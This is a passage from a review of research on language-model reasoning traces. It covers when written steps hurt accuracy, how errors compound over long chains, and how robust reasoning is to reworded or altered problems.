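Training can reduce this kind of commitment. Zhang trained Qwen3-VL-8B on drawn scenes with the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt, and the image always determined the correct answer. After training, the model's image effect on mirrored photographs with the old text in place rose from 1.3 to 90.7. The accuracy it lost by writing steps fell from 3.0 points to 0.1 on the main set of questions. The trial covered one model, but it suggests that the commitment comes from training rather than a fixed limit of the architecture.

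### A stated rule in place of a learned pattern

People can learn to recognise strings from an artificial grammar without being able to state its rules, and some experiments found that looking for the rules makes them worse at it. Liu and colleagues gave models 15 strings generated by a hidden grammar and asked whether a new string belonged with them. The wrong strings differed from correct ones by a single letter. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote out steps first. On a smaller sample, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o without steps scored 94.0%, though reasoning may not account for the whole gap because these are different models. Written steps did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, but its direct score was only 65.9%.

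Writing out a rule can make it harder for a model to learn the exceptions. In one experiment, models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn every label when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote steps. With steps, it levelled off at about eight correct labels out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature. When the prompt told the models to match licence plates, those that wrote steps did as well as those that answered directly.

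Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found a similar problem when they tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles. The prompt showed several inputs and outputs that followed a rule, and the model had to produce the output for a new input. Direct answers were on average 5.1 points more accurate than answers that followed written steps. In two sets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the gap widened as they added more.

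Part of the loss came from the distance that written reasoning put between the examples and the answer. Accuracy generally fell when models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down before they answered. It rose when Zheng and colleagues moved the reasoning in front of the examples, but stayed below that of direct answers. Such filler can therefore lower accuracy on this kind of task, even though it helps some models with arithmetic.

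The models were also bad at finding the rule. On MiniSCAN, a set of puzzles about translating into an invented language, they stated the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet their accuracy with written steps was 16.7%. Many correct answers must therefore have come from patterns the models had picked up but not stated. Wrong rules made those patterns less useful but didn't replace them completely.

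Early reasoning models gave mixed results on three of the nine sets. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 scored without steps. o1-mini scored 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%. Newer reasoning models may do better, because a reasoning model can check a proposed rule against the examples and try another. The direct evidence that stated rules lower accuracy comes from models from 2024 and early 2025, and it is weaker for current models than the evidence on images.

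Two studies from 2026 suggest that related problems persist. *BrainBench* reports that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, but sometimes led models away from a correct first answer on questions involving simple physics or tricks of wording. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that models failed more often on questions about what other people believe when they reasoned for longer. Harder questions may cause both longer reasoning and more failures, but limiting the length of the reasoning also helped, which suggests that some of the extra reasoning was harmful.

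Losing a learned pattern can be useful when the pattern is a prejudice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the finding about artificial grammars to word associations and reports that reasoning reduced some of the models' implicit social biases.

### Logic statements with long proofs

Logic was one of the areas where Sprague and colleagues found clear gains, but written proofs can also lower accuracy there. For *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a dataset of over 23 million logic statements with computer-checkable proofs. They trained some models to write a proof before deciding whether a statement was true, and others to decide immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

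They compared groups of statements by breadth (the number of different statements of a given size) and depth (the number of steps in a proof). Written proofs generally helped on broad groups with shorter proofs. Direct answers were better on narrow groups, by as much as 50 points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the group with the longest proofs. The statements in that group concern whether every pigeon can have its own hole when each may use only certain holes.

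This doesn't contradict the theorems that some serial problems need written steps. Depth here counts the steps of one fixed search method, including its dead ends, and a model may be able to reach the answer in fewer steps. In the other narrow group, for example, the model only had to check whether a proposition appeared in a list, which attention can do without intermediate results.

The models that wrote proofs made fewer outright mistakes about what was true or false, but on deep groups they often kept writing and never reached an answer. Such failures are part of the wider problem of errors that grow with the length of a trace.

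Tong and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether two symbols lay on the same chain. The longest chain it could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of its width when it listed the symbols in between. The Kempner Institute's summary of the work, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), explains that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. When there were more separate chains, however, direct answers became less accurate on distances longer than those in training, while answers with a written list did not.

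The large models in this study learned from fixed proofs that the researchers supplied. Current reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning and can learn when to stop, so the 50-point gap may not apply to them.

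## Why do long reasoning traces go wrong?

A longer trace lets a model do more computation, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a single mistake ruins the answer, even a very reliable model will fail once the trace is long enough. How soon that happens depends on how often the model makes mistakes, whether it corrects them, and whether they cluster on particular steps.

### The compounding calculation

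Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance that a trace of n steps contains no error is then p^n.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of all traces are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula used in the last column from the same assumptions. A model's success rate falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

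In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this calculation to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed to fail on long outputs. But Sinha and colleagues point out that it also implies small improvements are valuable. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Both conclusions change if the model can correct itself. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of its steps but later notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the second row of the table applies instead of the first.

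Whether errors depend on each other matters as much as how often they occur. A model might misread one problem in a hundred and get every step of that problem wrong, but otherwise make no mistakes. It would then get 99% of its steps right and 99% of its traces right, whether the traces have 100 steps or 1,000.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a less extreme form of dependence, in which most of the risk falls on a few key tokens. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct trace is about

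(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. Suppose a trace of 1,000 tokens has 10 key tokens with a 5% error rate, and the others are always right. It succeeds 60% of the time. If a trace of 10,000 tokens has only 20 key tokens, it still succeeds 36% of the time, whereas the same average error rate as in the shorter trace, spread evenly, would leave less than 1%. The argument therefore depends on the number of key tokens growing much more slowly than the trace.

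### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning to test how errors depend on one another. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

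The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors.

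Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, makes it harder for a trace to recover from a mistake. It doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, because it can't cause the first error. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers.

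Written reasoning also let models add many more numbers in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, all with at least 80% accuracy. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. But Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in theory do these additions in parallel, so the result does not show that GPT-5 can carry out 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before.

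### Two formulas for growing error

Two studies from 2026 replace the constant error rate with one that grows with the length of the task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They assume that attention is always slightly inaccurate and that these inaccuracies add up over the text. The model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold.

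Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares this formula, with r set to 0.0001 for illustration, with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
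|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays high for longer than it would with independent errors, then drops faster, which can look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested a formula based on accumulating noise on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results well, though it failed completely in one case. Assuming independent errors gave a poor fit.

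Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, let the error rate rise steadily with each step. In their formula, the chance of an error at step d is ε₀ + g × d, and the chance of a flawless trace of m steps is at most

exp(−m × ε₀ − g × m(m + 1) / 2)

For GPT-4o, they estimated ε₀ as 0.02 and g as 0.001, so the error rate is 2.1% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth. The formula then gives about 35% accuracy at 30 steps, close to the 34% they measured. A constant error rate of 2% would have given 55%.

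The two formulas give different predictions for very long tasks. Guo and colleagues' curve falls faster than it would at any constant error rate, while Raju and Netrapalli's eventually falls more slowly. Both predict accuracy close to zero at those lengths, so it is hard to tell which is right. A good fit also doesn't establish the cause of the errors. Raju and Netrapalli got about as good a fit when they assumed that the noise accumulates more slowly, and a formula with one more adjustable number fitted Guo and colleagues' data better than their own formula did.

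### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo and colleagues tested twelve models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, on tasks that require tracking an exact state. In their main task, the model rearranges a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbouring items, and writes out the list after every swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Other tasks involved simple automata, modular arithmetic, logic circuits and the variables in a Python program. The researchers also selected problems from existing tests of bug fixing, web navigation and database queries.

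A model's "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which its accuracy falls below 50%. On the swapping puzzles, it ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini, with GPT-4o at 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. On the bug-fixing, navigation and database problems, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons between 19 and 26.

On swapping puzzles deeper than 20, the models scored 17 to 42% on their own and 76 to 94% with a tool. The tool was an exact solver that returned the whole solution, so the models only had to call it correctly and report the result. The remaining failures were mistakes in those two steps. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on what a tool can add. The models also scored higher with the solver at every depth measured, so the horizon is not the point where tools start to help.

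Guo and colleagues think the horizon is a limit set by the transformer architecture. Encouraging models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one point, and telling them the exact number of swaps raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on puzzles of depth 5, but by 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20.

This is weak evidence for an architectural limit. The training experiment covered one small model and a modest number of examples, and its failure doesn't show that all other training would fail. For example, the small transformer described earlier did learn four-digit multiplication, but only after practising with written steps. The theorems about written traces also count against such a limit, since an idealised transformer can keep track of a state for as many steps as it writes.

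Guo and colleagues' analysis does not establish the cause either. They estimate that a single attention layer of GPT-4o's presumed size could distinguish about 2^18,425 states (18,425 bits), while recording the order of 16 items takes only about 44 bits. They conclude that total capacity is not the problem and suggest that attention spreads too thinly as the trace grows. But the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their theory requires, and they did not measure the effect that would have to account for the rest.

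The horizon grows with model size, from 19 or 20 steps for the smallest models to 28 for those with about 70 billion parameters. But the small o3-mini had a longer horizon than o3, which Guo and colleagues attribute to how it reasons. They ran OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort and regard the results for reasoning models as lower bounds. The range of 19 to 31 steps was measured on these models with these prompts, and better training or more reasoning could extend it.

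### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study of such failures is Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
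- In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a single row. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Some experiments also included o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, accuracy fell to about zero with or without reasoning.

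The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, at 24 moves in Checkers Jumping and at only 11 moves in River Crossing. The models at first wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, then began to write less near the point of collapse, although most were far below the 64,000-token limit. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same point. For Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method, not just finding it. The Checkers Jumping result is less informative because the method supplied was a search that tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so the models still had to find the solution.

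### Output limits, unsolvable puzzles and scoring

In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the experiment confused reasoning with the ability to type out a long answer. For example, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks has 8,191 moves, which at ten tokens per move would exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. Lawsen argued that models have some awareness of such limits, which could also explain why they wrote less on harder puzzles.

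Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. They replied that the collapse began at 100 to 200 moves, where space was not a problem. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 out of 1,023, so a lack of space was not the direct cause of those errors. But a model with a 1% chance of error on each move would also make its first mistake at around move 100 on average.

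Some of the original River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs need a boat for four people, but the models had a boat for three. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The main result for River Crossing still holds, because most models had already failed with three pairs.

The scoring also made the collapse look more abrupt. One wrong move made the whole answer wrong, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right, whatever the puzzle's size, would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten.

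Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random choices between tokens cause the errors in long reasoning traces by having DeepSeek-R1 always write the most likely token. The model then did slightly worse on Tower of Hanoi, and its share of correct solutions at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause of the errors.

Compounding errors can't explain every failure. A model needs only 94% accuracy per move to solve half of all 11-move puzzles, yet the models failed at River Crossing puzzles of that length, sometimes as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles are rare in training data. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles, as Lawsen also argued.

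Critics also asked why the models had to list every move, since the same models could write a short Python program that prints the full solution. Shojaee and colleagues answered that writing a program would not test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Listing the moves tests how reliably the models follow a method that, as the program shows, they know.

### Newer models and the hardest moves

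*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested newer models on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, again without tools. Unlike in the original experiment, the prompt gave a strategy that identifies a correct move directly, and the main methods split the solution across many separate calls to the model.

In the simplest version, the model received the current board in each call and had to return one move and the resulting board. With 11 checkers per side, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles this way. Taking several answers for each move and choosing the most common one raised this to 76%. With 13 per side, it solved none, even with this voting.

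The failures came from a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time, so voting often selected the wrong answer. In most of these errors, the model chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when it wrote the new board. The difficult moves differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on a model's habits than on the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé think numbering the checkers might help, though they did not test this.

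A little more context made these moves easier. On the hardest move in a puzzle with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses this effect. When a model's answers for a move disagree, LEAD has the model write out eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, then takes a vote among the predictions for the disputed move.

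With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers per side. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved 80% of those with 17 per side, which take 323 moves. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* began to fail at 24 moves, so the collapse reported there was not a fixed limit on what language models can do. However, LEAD used about 43 million tokens for each of GPT-5.2's longest solutions, and much of the gain may come from the supplied strategy and the separate calls. The result doesn't show how far GPT-5.2 would get in a single trace.

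### A 128-step logic chain

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026), a benchmark, appears to show that even small open-weight models can follow long chains of rules. Each prompt lists rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", with random names in place of the letters. Given that A is true, the model must say whether the last item is true. With 128 rules, most of the 16 models were right at least 95% of the time. The lowest score was 70%, by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

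However, the correct answer was always "True". The seven models without reasoning training all scored 100%, even though they could write at most 128 tokens, which is too few to spell out 128 steps. They may have answered "True" without working out the answer.

Another part of the benchmark makes this more likely. Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the middle of a five-step chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The same seven models scored 0% or close to it, usually because they still answered "True". Models with reasoning training scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. These lower scores are hard to interpret because the prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when rules conflict. The benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that these models can reason reliably over 128 steps.

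### Long proofs with a checker

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

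Even one uncaught error per million lines would have left about 17 errors in the first of these proofs. A checker lets a model try again when it makes a mistake. If a model gets 99% of steps right and can try each step up to three times, it completes a 1,000-step task 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.004% without a checker. This assumes that the attempts are independent. A checker also helps with hard steps. If only one attempt in ten is right, a majority vote will probably fail, but a model with a checker will find a correct answer within 50 attempts more than 99% of the time.

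These proofs show that systems built around language models can produce long chains of exact reasoning. They don't show that a model could write such a chain in a single trace without mistakes. The puzzles can still test that, and they can also reveal specific weaknesses, such as miscounting a row of identical symbols.

A model's unaided error rate matters most when nothing checks its intermediate steps, and a 50% success rate is rarely good enough for such work. By Guo and colleagues' formula, GPT-4o's horizon shrinks from 22 steps at a 50% success rate to about two at 95%.

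## Does written reasoning survive changes in the wording and layout of a problem?

A model can solve a problem in one form and fail on it in another, even if both forms need the same steps. Its reasoning is robust if it gives the same answer to equivalent problems. These three, for instance, are equivalent:

| Form | Problem |
|---|---|
| Story | Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many pencils does she have left? |
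| Words about numbers | Multiply three by twelve, then subtract seven. What is the result? |
| Equation | x = 3 × 12 − 7. Find x. |

*Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such forms and paraphrases on five models that answered directly. Even slight paraphrases could lower accuracy. Some models that did badly when answering directly did much better when they had to write Python code, but writing code didn't make every model more robust.

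Researchers usually report how far accuracy drops between the original problems and the altered ones. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) instead counts flips, where a model solves the original problem but not the altered version. The two measures can differ because altering a problem sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

### Altered arithmetic problems

Many of these tests start from the school word problems in GSM8K. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reviews the main ones. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the problems but kept the solution method. Models' accuracy fell by up to 15%, and by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't.

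Gao and colleagues created GSM-Hard by using much larger numbers in the problems. Accuracy fell by about 70% with an ordinary chain of thought but by only 14% when the model wrote a program for a computer to run, so most of the loss came from arithmetic. Programs helped less on GSM-Plus, which changes problems in eight ways. When the problems contained unnecessary information, accuracy fell by 41 to 44% with programs and by 32 to 39% with a chain of thought. *TREAT* (2026) lists later benchmarks that apply similar changes to harder mathematics.

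Newer models lose much less on the original test. Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of GSM-Symbolic problems. With a chain of thought, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. Eighteen answers changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 1.4 and 1.7 points with two methods that used programs, and the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

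Some of the remaining errors may come from unclear questions. In one problem, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". He ends up with 200 items if "the number of cannolis" means those he just bought, or 240 if it means all the cannoli he now has. Both program methods failed on 9 of 11 altered versions of this problem, and the chain of thought failed on 2. The small overall drop doesn't prove that Haiku reasons more robustly than older models, because GSM-Symbolic had been public since 2024 and could have been in Haiku's training data.

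### The same program with new numbers

If two problems differ only in their numbers, one program should solve both. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) used this idea to separate errors of method from errors of arithmetic. They tested six models on 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 versions with new numbers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of the models on the original and changed problems.

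| Model | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 93.7 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 55.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 |

Programs narrowed the gap for every model on GSM8K but did not close it. The drops were mostly larger on competition problems from MATH.

These figures probably exaggerate the models' weakness. About 8% of the changed GSM8K problems and 17% of the changed MATH problems had a wrong answer in the answer key, so even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them. Zhou and colleagues say that removing these problems changed the gap only modestly. New numbers can also make rounding necessary, for example when a question asks for the minimum number of books and the calculation gives a fraction. In one test, automatically rounding the answers raised Llama's accuracy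 on the changed problems from 69% to 76%. Kutakh's much smaller drop, on problems with the same kind of change, also suggests that the quality of the altered problems matters a great deal.

Zhou and colleagues then trained two of the models on GSM8K solutions written as programs. Llama became more consistent, and the number of problems where it solved the original but failed at least one variant fell from 431 to about 212. But its accuracy rose by about five points on both the originals and the variants, so the gap between them hardly narrowed. The improvement in consistency mostly disappeared when Llama had to write a chain of thought or solve problems from MATH. In some cases, the model had learned to make the same mistake on every version.

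### A model trained on two operations

A model might fail on altered problems because its written steps imitate examples from its training. This is hard to test on commercial models because their training data is secret. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, on puzzles about strings of letters.

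The main experiments used two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Asked to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

The models got every puzzle right when the test resembled their training. Zhao and colleagues then changed the test in three ways:

- **Task.** If a model had seen three of the four possible pairs of operations, it got only 0.01% of puzzles with the fourth pair right. If the test included an operation it had never seen, it got none right.
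- **Length.** A model trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. It tended to add or remove letters to make its steps the usual length. Models also failed when the number of operations differed from the number in training.
- **Format.** The researchers inserted a meaningless token, deleted a token or replaced one with noise. Accuracy fell steadily as they made more changes, and insertions did the most harm.

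The models' mistakes often followed patterns from their training. A model that was never trained on F1 twice in a row wrote the correct intermediate string but then gave a wrong answer, apparently because it copied the closest pair from its training. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 gave correct answers when the order was reversed, but its intermediate strings were wrong because it still applied F1 first. Its answers were correct because both orders give the same result. When Zhao and colleagues used a pair of operations whose order does matter, the answers were wrong too.

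They conclude that a chain of thought works on problems close to the training data and is otherwise a "brittle mirage".

### Do small models represent large ones?

Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reveal much about how large models reason. He also argues that these puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or go back after a mistake. Real reasoning models do both in ordinary language, with phrases such as "wait". People also reason badly outside their field, so a fair test would compare the models with people.

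Model size alone doesn't explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the puzzles, which got 8.5% and 0.01% of new combinations right, respectively. With 5% noise in the prompt, their accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and 10%. But both models had just been trained on one narrow kind of puzzle, so the results don't show how they would handle a new problem explained in plain English.

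Some of the tests were also impossible to pass. A model or a person who has only seen F1 can't know what F2 means. If a letter is missing from the prompt, the model may have no way to know which letter it was. These changes don't produce equivalent problems, so tests that use them can't measure robustness. The failures on new combinations and lengths are better evidence, because the model had seen every operation it needed.

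Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a model's error that grows with the distance between the training and test problems. If the two sets do not overlap, as with four-letter and five-letter strings, the bound is higher than the largest possible error, so it doesn't predict that the model will fail.

In a more natural example from the press coverage, a Google model wrote that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder repeated the question for its article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly.

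### New problems made of familiar steps

Written steps can make an unfamiliar problem easier by dividing it into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned only to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can write 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, compared models trained on worked solutions with models trained only on questions and answers. In one task, six-layer transformers had to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. They were trained on lists of complexity 4 and 16, then tested on lists of complexity 10. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on the familiar lists, but accuracy on the new ones was 75% with written steps and 14% without. On a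 path-counting task, the scores on new problems were 81% and 21%. Even with ten million training examples, the models without written steps reached only about 30%.

The solutions in the training examples had to be detailed. When the researchers randomly removed half or more of the steps, the models did worse on new problems. The new problems were between the training problems in length, so this experiment doesn't show that models can handle much longer ones.

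Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested Qwen3-4B on longer problems. Their puzzles resemble those of Zhao and colleagues but use five kinds of operation, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on puzzles with three and nine operations.

| Operations in each training example | With steps: 3 → 9 | Without steps: 3 → 9 |
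|---|---|---|
| One | 91.8 → 22.3 | 10.9 → 0.7 |
| Three | 99.3 → 79.3 | 75.9 → 5.1 |
| Three or five | 100 → 90.4 | 51.0 → 5.7 |

In another experiment, one of the operations appeared only in single-step examples. The models still solved 67 to 87% of nine-step puzzles.

The layout of the written steps mattered too. Each step normally restated the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues left out some of this information, accuracy on seven-step puzzles fell from 85% to 68%. Layout also matters in their theory, which bounds the error on the whole problem by the sum of the errors on the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step. The bound gets worse if the steps look different from those in training.

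Qwen3-4B is smaller than the Qwen3-14B model that failed on new combinations in Zhao and colleagues' study, so size can't explain the difference. More varied training probably helped, since Liang and colleagues used five operations instead of two. Their operations also had names whose meanings a pretrained model may already have learned. Neither study tested these explanations separately. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), written steps raised accuracy on unfamiliar sorting problems from 18% to 92%, but on another task the models failed to generalise with or without them.

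### How a change in the prompt affects a chain

The worked examples in a prompt can affect accuracy as much as the problem itself. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which accuracy depended on the order of the steps and the relevance of the examples. Examples with noisy or off-topic reasoning reliably lowered accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tried to work out mathematically how such a disturbance travels through a chain of thought. They represent the prompt as a vector x and the model's state after step k as

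h_k = f(h_(k−1), x)

so the model reads the whole prompt again at every step. They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in its inputs can cause only a proportionally small change in its output. One constant, γ, limits how much of a difference in the previous state survives a step. Another, C, limits how much a difference in the prompt adds at each step. If the prompt changes by δ and γ is less than 1, the change in the state after K steps is at most

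(A × γ^K + C × (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)) × ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible change after the first step, relative to the size of δ. The first part fades as K grows. The second approaches C / (1 − γ), because the altered prompt keeps affecting every new step. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps shrink the effect of a disturbance but can't remove it, even in an infinitely long chain.

The formula supports the first half of this conclusion only if A is greater than C / (1 − γ). Here are its values for C = 1, γ = 0.5 and two choices of A:

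| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| A = 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |

Under the paper's definitions, A can't be greater than C. Both versions of the chain start from the same blank state, so after one step they can differ only by what the prompt adds. The second row is therefore the relevant one, and its bound rises with each step. An upper bound above zero also doesn't prove that any effect remains.

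The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same questions with many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of reasoning steps they requested rose from 1 to 16, the variation generally fell and then levelled off. On MATH, it was 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.16 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. However, the second model was also more accurate, which could explain some of the difference because correct answers always agree.

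To find out which properties of a model affect its sensitivity to the prompt, Wang and colleagues analysed linear self-attention, a simplified transformer with one layer and no softmax. It treats the whole prompt as a single vector. They assumed that training has found the best parameters, that the vectors can't exceed a certain length, and that each layer passes on only a fixed fraction of its input unchanged. In this model, longer vectors make the output more sensitive to the prompt. In the tests on real models, sensitivity correlated moderately with the length of the input vectors (0.51) and weakly with the length of the internal vectors (0.23).

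This analysis leaves out the choice of tokens. In a real chain of thought, a tiny change in probability can replace one word with another and lead the rest of the reasoning in a different direction, so the final effect may not be proportional to the original change.

### Reasoning models in 2026

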